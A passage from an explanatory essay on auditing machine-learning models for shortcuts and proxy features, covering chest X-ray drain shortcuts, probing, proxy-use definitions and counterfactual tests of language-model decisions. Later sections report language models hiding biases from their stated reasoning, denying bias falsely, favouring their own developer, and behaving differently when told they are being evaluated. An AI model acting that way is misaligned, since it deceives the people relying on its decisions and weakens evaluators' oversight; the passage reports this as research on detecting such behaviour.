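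The external scores probably still overstate how well the models detect COVID-19. In both datasets, more of the positive patients were men, and patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative images. A model could use either cue and keep its accuracy at the new hospitals. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their networks to predict sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the networks reached AUROCs of at least 0.949, even on images from the other dataset. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

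Removing one cue at a time achieved little. Cropping each image to its central 75% removed the text markers but did not improve external performance, and DeGrave suggests that the models switched to other shortcuts. Better data improved external performance. A model trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period reached an external AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the earlier Spanish dataset, despite having only about a twentieth as many training images.

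*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such problems in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. A "detective" is a classifier that responds to one property, such as sharpness. If it can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

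### With and without the drain

Investigators can also keep the same hospital and remove the cases that carry the proxy. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models to detect pneumothorax on images from CheXpert, a large public collection. They tested them on CheXpert and on another collection, NIH-CXR14. Each test set had 300 positive images and 300 negative ones without drains, and only the share of positive images with drains varied. These are the AUROCs after training on 24,000 images:

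| Positive test images | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap was even wider in earlier work on NIH-CXR14, where AUROC was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. More training data narrowed the gap only slightly on CheXpert, from 0.10 with 4,000 images to 0.08 with 24,000.

These results strongly suggest that the models relied on drains, but they don't prove it. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses that were easier to see. The test sets also contained no healthy lungs with drains, which would have been the most direct test of whether the models were detecting drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds a different kind of evidence. Pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers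 balanced the test data for drains.

Newer models still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn by matching X-rays to text such as radiologists' reports. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance overall. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning. In one case, the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and cited the chest drain when asked for its evidence.

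Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a linear probe on the activations of one of those six models. On NIH-CXR14 the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older studies. This may not be progress, because the drain labels for healthy lungs came from another model. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye, three were labelled drain-free but contained a drain. They had picked unusual images, so the overall error rate is unknown, but such errors mix the two groups and can hide a gap.

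A small gap also means little if the model doesn't work. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in its test set. Such a model would show no gap between patients with and without drains, because it would miss every case in both groups.

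### Trustworthy labels and the right shift

All these comparisons need labels that are reliable on the new data. In CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so some are wrong. Labels for the proxy can be just as unreliable. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the detector's most confident predictions to limit the errors. A hospital can pay radiologists to reread the X-rays, but the heating firm has no similar way to check its 40 new applicants.

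The investigator also has to guess which change will separate the proxy from the target. For example, they would sort X-rays by whether a drain is visible only if they already suspected that the model relied on drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing test data by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Geirhos and colleagues recommend test data that clearly differ from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and include cases that most current models fail on. Many datasets could meet these sensible conditions without making a model's particular shortcut fail.

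Collecting data from many hospitals doesn't guarantee that the link between a shortcut and the target will vary. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that marks where it is safe to cut during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Its images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries. But surgeons everywhere tend to hold their instruments where it is safe to cut, so instrument position predicted the safe zone in both the training and test images.

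Protserov and colleagues found a test that did not require labels. They compared the model's markings on pairs of video frames in which the instrument had moved but the background had hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means the markings are identical, agreement averaged 0.87 and fell to 0.67 in the worst video. Pasting instruments at random positions into the training images raised the average to 0.91, while accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed about the same. The test shows that the markings shift with the instrument, but it doesn't measure whether they are correct, since a model's markings could be identical in both frames and wrong in both.

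## Encoding a feature is not the same as relying on it

A linear probe can show that a model encodes a suspect feature, but not that the model relies on it. Suppose the last layer of the heating firm's model has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 if the applicant diagnosed the boiler correctly, and the second, a₂, is 1 if the applicant went to Northgate College. The model's score is 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂. A probe can predict Northgate attendance from a₂ with perfect accuracy, yet changing a₂ never changes the score. If we deleted a₂, a probe could still succeed on the 100 past applicants, because a₁ and a₂ were identical for all of them. But it would be using the diagnosis to predict attendance, so it would be wrong about all 40 new applicants.

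*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the feature, and that later layers may ignore what the probe found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that models of sentences can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. One way to check whether a model relies on a feature is amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the researchers who introduced this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match the feature's importance for the task.

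A model can also rely on a feature that probes recover poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in an image and computes separate activations for each patch of the image. They took a square that appeared in both a two-object image and a one-object image, and copied its activations from the first into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

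The way a researcher fits the probe also matters. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by giving a weight to each of many uncorrelated directions in the activations. The weight on one direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the feature in the sample, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has λ = 0. Even a direction unrelated to the feature has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the feature's standard deviation. Its weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, the weight is about 0.01 when σ is 1 and about 11 when σ is 0.001. An ordinary probe can therefore depend heavily on directions that hardly vary and that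 the network never uses.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The ordinary probe read birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty chosen for its effect on the output reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

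The ordinary probe did worse than the penalised one on held-out people, which would have been a warning. There was no such warning in a smaller network, where the ordinary probe was about ten times as accurate on held-out data but still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues tested only one large model, and they do not claim that a penalty guarantees a useful direction.

### Proxy use inside a decision rule

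*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as requiring both association and influence. A program has proxy use of a protected attribute Z, such as race or pregnancy, if an auditor can split the program into one part that computes an intermediate result that matches Z and another that uses that result in a way that can change the decision. Unlike the target Y*, Z may be easy to record.

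Their companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), uses the example of a bank that offers home loans. Suppose 100 people live in each of four zip codes. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, everyone in b₁ and b₂ is Black, and half the people in each zip code are interested in a loan.

| The bank offers loans to | White people offered a loan | Black people offered a loan | Proxy use of race |
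|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in w₁ and w₂ | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Yes |
| Everyone in w₁ and b₁ | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | No |
| Interested people in w₁ and w₂, uninterested people in b₁ and b₂ | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | Yes |

An auditor who compared only offer rates would see no difference between the last two rules. But the last rule first determines whether an applicant lives in a white area, which matches race perfectly, and then treats the two groups in opposite ways. Uninterested people seldom accept a loan, so nearly all the loans would go to white people.

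Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues measure both parts of the definition on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between an intermediate result U and the attribute Z is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once Z is known, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The influence of U is the chance that the decision changes when we replace one person's value of U with that of another person chosen at random. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

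In the bank's last rule, "lives in w₁ or w₂" has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5, because replacing its value at random changes it half the time, and every change flips the decision. In the middle rule, "lives in w₁ or b₁" also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is 0. If the programmer wrote the middle rule as two separate checks, the check for w₁ would have an association of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31, so an auditor with very low thresholds would flag a harmless rule.

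For a feature to count as a proxy, the association has to hold in both directions. In this example, a full zip code predicts race, but race doesn't predict which of two zip codes someone lives in. If prediction in one direction were enough, nearly every model with many inputs would count as using a proxy, because its inputs together usually predict race.

The definition depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's behaviour can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it does not remove proxy use. Another is that a model whose inputs are all independent of Z has no proxy use.

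Their algorithm checks every part of a program and reports the ones that exceed both thresholds. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable, as a bank's use of income might be. The method covers decision trees, random forests and linear models. Deep networks are harder to check because a feature may be spread over many activations and never appear as a separate step.

### Why the model uses the proxy

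A feature can be associated with a sensitive attribute and also influence a model's output for innocent reasons. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia clearly uses it, but the model does so because the allele causes the disease.

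Tschantz therefore separates several relationships. Capacity is how well a feature can predict the protected attribute, and proxy use means that the feature affects the output. There is a bottom-line impact if the output is associated with the attribute, and the use is consequential if it caused that association. The bank's last rule has capacity and proxy use but no bottom-line impact on offers. Two more relationships concern why the model uses the feature. It may do so because the feature predicts the attribute, or as a substitute because developers withheld the attribute.

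To test for substitution, an auditor can train one model with race among its inputs and one without. If the weight on zip code is large in the model without race and small in the model with it, zip code was probably standing in for race. This test can mislead when two features are equally accurate. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, might give each feature a weight of 0.5 when trained on both and a weight of 1 to either one when trained on it alone, so each would look like a substitute for the other.

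The test also requires a record of the withheld attribute. A firm can add race to its training data for an experiment, but not true job performance. Tschantz leaves this problem aside. In his parole example, the board predicts reconviction because it has no full record of reoffending, and he assumes everyone accepts reconviction as a reasonable label.

### Varying the encoding

A protected attribute can also be a legitimate clue, since many diseases become more common with age. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such cases called ShorT. ShorT changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the model's unfairness changes too.

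They began with a chest X-ray model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A linear predictor trained on the model's final activations estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4. The effusion model therefore encoded some information about age. Its error rates also varied with age, but this might have had another cause. ShorT tests the connection in five steps:

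1. The auditor adds a second output, or head, that predicts age from the same shared layers as the diagnosis.
2. During training, the age head produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the shared layers to predict age better. The auditor multiplies this gradient by a chosen number. A positive number strengthens the encoding of age, while a negative number reverses the gradient and weakens it.
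3. The auditor trains many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 multipliers and five random starting points for each, which made 125 models.
4. For each model, the auditor freezes the shared layers and trains a new predictor to see how much information about age remains. The auditor also measures "separation", which is how much the model's true and false positive rates vary with age. A separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of life.
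5. The auditor calculates the rank correlation between the age predictor's error and separation, leaving out models that diagnose poorly. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of the models on the two measures.

Brown and colleagues also made two versions of the training data by removing selected patients. The biased version had a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and the balanced version had almost none. The AUROC and separation figures below are for models without an age head.

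| Training data | Mean age with and without effusion | AUROC | Separation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 and 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 55.8 and 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 and 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The negative correlations mean that models with a smaller age error, which encoded age more strongly, were less fair. Models trained on the biased data had the highest AUROC, but only when the test data had the same bias.

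Measuring how well the models encoded age would not have been enough to reveal the problem. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

The sign of the correlation depends on how the auditor measures encoding. As encoding gets stronger, age error falls, but the AUROC for predicting race rises. Brown and colleagues used this AUROC in a second experiment, which studied race in models that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Its correlation with unfairness was +0.469, so stronger encoding again went with less fairness. For models that sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal, they used age error again and also found a positive correlation on the original data, but here it meant that models that encoded age more strongly were fairer.

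In a set of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied greatly with age. Yet the rank correlation was only −0.177 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older patients, for example, or the data may have included too few of them. The evidence against a shortcut is fairly weak, since −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

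Researchers tested ShorT in a simulation where they controlled the shortcut, a coloured square added to pictures of handwritten digits. It detected all 50 strong shortcuts and raised three false alarms in 50 cases where the colour was a weak clue. But it tests a way of training models, so an auditor who has only a finished model cannot use it. It also requires records of the attribute and a multiplier that reliably changes the encoding.

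### When the label makes the proxy look useful

Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair and does not "considerably improve performance". They measure both fairness and performance against the label, so a proxy feature that helps predict a biased label will look legitimate.

The invented clinic that used cost as a label shows how this could happen. Its model encoded each patient's group and made no errors against the label, so it looked perfectly fair. Suppose gradient reversal removes all information about the group and leaves only need. The model's best estimate is then $850 per level of need, the average for the two groups. It now offers extra care to everyone at levels 9 and 10, which means 20 patients from each group.

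This is much closer to what the clinic wanted. But measured against cost, the new model misses 10 expensive patients in group A and wrongly selects 20 cheaper ones in group B. Its false positive rate is 0% in group A and 20% in group B. ShorT would suggest that encoding the group makes the model both more accurate and fairer.

Similarly, the normal-or-abnormal X-ray model was fairer when it encoded age more strongly. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model had made too little use of age. But age-biased labels could produce the same correlation, and ShorT can't distinguish the two explanations. Brown and colleagues do list proxy labels among the other causes of unfairness that an auditor should consider.

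### Two newer tools

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 detectors in one toolkit, most of which need only a model's embeddings, the activations that represent each case. They define a shortcut as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

which means that, among cases with the same label Y, the embedding E still contains information about the attribute A. In the terms used here, this is encoding. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding it does not show that the model relies on the attribute.

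The definition also assumes that the label is correct. At the invented clinic, patients with the same cost had different needs depending on their group. An embedding that contained only true need would therefore reveal the group among patients with the same cost, and the definition would count it as containing a shortcut.

The detectors often disagree. Three of the 13 that Cajas and colleagues benchmarked reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that had none. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in embeddings from one collection of chest X-rays, and three or four detected race. Linear probes found sex easily but missed race, perhaps because the embeddings encode race less linearly. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated false alarms on the artificial data, but few of the X-ray results would meet that standard.

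Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tests capacity before anyone trains a model. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the method. The test divides a feature's values into regions and finds the one with the highest share of people from a protected group. It flags the feature if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is how many times more common the region's values must be among group members than among everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of the population and B is 19, the threshold is 83%. Using the same B for every group avoids demanding much stronger evidence for small groups.

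Examining regions separately can reveal proxies that an average can miss. In one artificial dataset, a feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but 91% of the people in one region belonged to the group. In American census data, with B set to 3, the lowest levels of education narrowly passed the threshold as a proxy for "some other race".

The test doesn't use the label, so a biased label can't distort it, but it also doesn't measure what a model does with the feature. It would flag zip code under all three of the bank's rules, including the harmless one. It can also miss features that reveal race only in combination. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, and Sharma warns that the test fails if the tested feature, such as zip code, was an input to that estimate.

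## Changing one feature and watching the decision

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. The heating firm could take an application, replace Northgate College with a similar college, and leave everything else the same, including the boiler diagnosis. If the model consistently recommends an interview for one version in this counterfactual pair but not the other, its decision depends on the college. The firm doesn't need the label or the target (whether the applicant is a good technician), because it compares only the model's two answers.

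The method works even on questions that nobody can check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. In one version of the prompt, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swapped the causes. The number of spots is the same either way, so the estimates should be too. But about 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 fell on the side of the threshold that helped the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 and an expected 50% for a model that ignored the promised donations.

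Researchers tested employers this way before they tested models. In a résumé audit, they send out invented applications that differ in one respect, such as the name, and count the replies. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so auditors usually have to compare averages across employers, but a model can judge both versions of every application in separate runs.

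### An automated search

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this method for language models that make decisions about people. They use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. An unverbalized bias is one that the model rarely mentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

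They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model decided whom to interview for a job (1,336 résumés), whose loan to approve (2,500 synthetic applications) and whom to admit to a university (1,500 synthetic applications).

For each task, the pipeline sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person, such as gender or writing tone. For each concept, it describes one edit that would add or strengthen the concept and another that would remove or weaken it. A second language model follows these instructions to write two versions of each application.

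Before the main test, the pipeline filters the concepts in two ways. Another language model rates a sample of each concept's pairs from 1 to 5 on how well they isolate the concept, and the pipeline keeps the concept only if at least 75% of those pairs score 4 or 5. The pipeline also drops any concept that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. The tested model then decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the sample grows in stages for the concepts that remain.

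### Counting flipped decisions

A single flip proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same application. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, though, whereas reliance on the edited feature pushes more of them one way. McNemar's test checks for this imbalance. If b pairs flip one way and c pairs flip the other, the statistic is

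(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose the heating firm tests 1,000 pairs. In 60 of them only the Northgate version gets an interview, in 25 only the other version does, and in 915 the decision is the same for both. The Northgate versions get 35 more interviews, an effect of 3.5 percentage points. The statistic is 35²/85 = 14.4, and the probability of random flips producing a result at least this lopsided is about 0.00015.

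The statistic leaves out the 915 unchanged pairs because they contain no evidence about direction, but it does depend on the number of flips. With 300 flips one way and 265 the other, the effect would still be 3.5 points, but the statistic would be only 2.2 (p = 0.14), which could easily be chance.

Testing more concepts makes false alarms more likely. If the firm tested 50 irrelevant concepts at the usual threshold of 0.05, it could expect two or three to look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. For 50 concepts, the threshold is 0.001. The Northgate result easily meets it, and would still be significant if the firm tested up to about 340 concepts.

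Looking at the results after every stage creates further chances for a false alarm, so the pipeline sets a stricter threshold early on:

αₛ = 2(1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the inputs tested so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cut-off that matches the final threshold. With 50 concepts, z is 3.29, and halfway through the data the threshold is about 0.000003. If the firm's 1,000 pairs were only half of its applications, it would have to keep testing. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once its chance of reaching significance, estimated by simulation, falls below 1%. The two stopping rules cut the cost of the whole study by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

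Finally, another language model reads the tested model's reasoning on the flipped pairs. If the reasoning cites the concept in more than 30% of the responses, the pipeline drops it because the bias is not hidden.

To test the whole pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to plant biases in Gemma 3 27B, telling it to hide 40 of them and state another 40 openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the language model that checks the reasoning misclassified them as cited in Gemma's reasoning. It correctly filtered out all 40 biases that Gemma was told to state.

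### What the search found

In one of the clearest results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion (p = 0.0000009 over 2,500 inputs). It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical financial details, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

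The table gives the range of effects in percentage points for each kind of unverbalized bias, and the number of models that had it.

| Favoured version | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.8 to 5.1 (five models) | 1.5 to 2.8 (five) | 2.6 to 6.0 (three) |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 2.7 to 5.1 (five) | 2.0 to 6.0 (two) | 2.6 to 5.8 (four) |
| Minority religion | none found | 3.7 (one) | none found |
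| Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 (one) | none found | none found |
| Good English | none found | 2.1 to 4.8 (three) | none found |
| Formal tone | none found | 3.3 to 4.4 (two) | none found |

Every gender bias favoured women and every racial bias favoured minorities, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Other researchers had already found biases in the same direction with realistic hiring prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as smaller than the 50% gap in the 2004 experiment, but the units differ. For example, a rise in callbacks from 6% to 9% of résumés is an increase of 50%, or three percentage points.

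Of the 52 reported biases, 17 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which seems odd for results that passed such a strict test. This is probably because the intervals come from a formula for two separate groups of people, which ignores the pairing. If the heating firm's model selected about half of all applicants for interviews, that formula would give an interval from about −0.9 to 7.9 points, while one that uses the pairing would give 1.7 to 5.3.

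"None found" also doesn't mean the models ignored a feature. Arcuschin and colleagues found that good English raised the interview rate in hiring by 21.5 points, but their pipeline filtered it out because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, partly because its reasoning mentions personal characteristics so often. For one racial concept in admissions, it did so in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Someone looking for proxy features should therefore also keep the results that were filtered out, since a model can rely on a proxy openly.

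Nor does a significant result show which individual decisions the feature changed. Some of the heating firm's 60 flips towards Northgate were probably random, and nothing in the data marks them. Betley and colleagues instead estimate the share of biased answers:

(share favoured with the intervention − share favoured without it) / (1 − share favoured without it)

For Claude Opus 4.8 and the giraffe-style questions, the estimated share of answers affected by the bias is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%. The formula assumes that the bias either has no effect on an answer or pushes it all the way to the favoured side. Betley and colleagues then compared the estimate with what the models wrote in their reasoning. Claude models denied any bias in so many answers that some of the denials had to be false, though nobody could tell which ones.

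### Does the edit change only one thing?

This comparison assumes that the two versions differ in only one feature, but language models often make other changes when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score the quality of texts and whose scores are used to train other models. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel and leave everything else alone, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though the reward model penalized opening vowels.

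Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o edits the first rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again, and the auditor compares the two rewrites instead of using the original. Neither rewrite contains the typing errors, and in this example both scored −5.6, which correctly suggests that the opening letter has no effect. As the researchers added more errors across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from it.

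They prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their influence on the score must simply add to the influence of the feature. Let r(1) and r(0) be the parts of the score that depend on the text with and without the feature, and let e₁ and e₂ be the side effects in the two rewrites. The difference between the rewrites is then

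[r(1) + e₂] − [r(0) + e₁]

Since e₁ and e₂ have the same average, they cancel when we average over many texts, leaving r(1) − r(0). On real reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Some of what looked like a preference for length was probably a preference for other things that long answers tend to contain.

Arcuschin and colleagues get some of the same protection by having one language model write both versions of each application, so side effects such as corrected errors should appear in both. But this doesn't help when the side effects depend on the direction of the edit. When they tested résumé length, the longer versions were only 4.9% longer than the originals, while the shorter ones were 34.9% shorter and had lost many of the applicant's achievements. Rewriting twice wouldn't fix this either, because the first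 assumption fails.

The quality filter removed 42% of all the concepts it checked, including the length concepts, and 65% of those for hiring. One of the hiring concepts it removed was the prestige of the applicant's school, which is close to what the heating firm wants to test. The edits for that concept replaced elite universities with community colleges, but often also changed a bachelor's degree to a lower one. The search is therefore better at testing features that a few words can change, such as a name or a pronoun, than features that run through a whole career.

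Even a short edit can change several things a model might respond to. QwQ-32B favoured résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require it. This could reflect a preference for bilingual applicants or for applicants the model takes to be Hispanic. Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on 200 résumés each with four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and had little effect in the others. This suggests an ethnic or cultural component, but none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

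An edit can also change too little. If the heating firm replaces "Northgate College" but leaves "captain of the Northgate rowing team", the model may still infer the college and give the same decision. The firm would then wrongly conclude that the college doesn't matter.

### Strange inputs and missing concepts

A pair can isolate one feature and still describe somebody unlikely to exist. In the religion example, the applicant with a Hindu affiliation was called Miguel Garcia. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated this as possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian and as a strong income when it described him as African American. An application with a more ordinary income might not have prompted the same reasoning. The 6.0-point effect across all the pairs for this concept is better evidence than the single case, although all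 the loan applications were synthetic.

Models may also notice something odd about a test. Betley and colleagues found that most models recognised the note about the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, and that telling the models they were being evaluated reduced the bias on average. The researchers therefore tried more natural prompts. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference.

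The search also tests only concepts that the language model proposes or people add to the list, so it misses any feature that neither proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. They found a gender bias in every run, and biases towards good English and formal tone in four, but a bias towards ethnic minorities in only two. No two runs contradicted each other. The differences are partly due to the strict statistical tests, which miss many small effects, so a concept's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model does not rely on it.

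### When reliance is legitimate

Suppose that every premise holds and the heating firm's model does rely on Northgate. If the college runs an excellent course in boiler repair, its graduates may be better technicians than their answers to one question suggest, and a sensible recruiter would take the college into account. The pairs show that the model uses the feature, but they would look the same whether or not the course was any good, so the firm needs evidence about the target to decide whether the model should use it.

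The results on writing style raise the same question. A lender might argue that careful English in an application goes with careful handling of money. That may be false, or true but unfair to people who learned English late. Flipped decisions can't settle either point. Whether the model mentions the feature doesn't settle it either. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested an older model, Gemma-2-9B, the only unverbalized bias they reported was towards applicants who asked for small loans relative to their income, which any lender would consider. (With p = 0.001 and 281 concepts, even this result misses the corrected threshold of 0.00018.)

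A better prompt can sometimes rule out an innocent explanation. In the question about the AI bubble, a model might reasonably assume that the user was asking about the named company in particular. So Betley and colleagues also asked for the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI at any company, and named a company only in a tag at the end of a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic when the tweet tagged it.

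In another experiment, they asked coding agents to grade texts that all came from the same language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to texts attributed to more capable models. The agents could read the texts, so they didn't need the name as a clue to quality, as a grader who couldn't read them might.

### Averaging over the edits

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, the same edits can help remove it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of each input for every value of the shortcut feature, run the model on all of them and average the predictions:

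f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(xₛ)

Here M is the model's predicted probability, xₛ is the input edited to have shortcut value s, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. The heating firm would score every applicant both with and without Northgate. If the weights don't depend on where the applicant actually studied, the result doesn't either.

Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one set of weights gives the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. Each value's weight is its probability in the training data, given the rest of the relevant content. For a Northgate version, the weight is the share of past applicants with the same boiler diagnosis who went to Northgate. Because these weights depend on the training data, Matton and colleagues conclude that the trained model and unlabelled test data are generally not enough to identify them.

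For example, suppose the model gives an applicant a 75% chance of being a good technician when the form lists Northgate and a 25% chance when it doesn't. The table shows two training histories that would each produce these predictions.

| Good technicians from Northgate | Other applicants from Northgate | Best weight on the Northgate version | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
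| 90% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |

The firm can't determine from the model's two predictions which history is correct. New applications without outcomes may not help either, because the link between college and skill could have changed since training.

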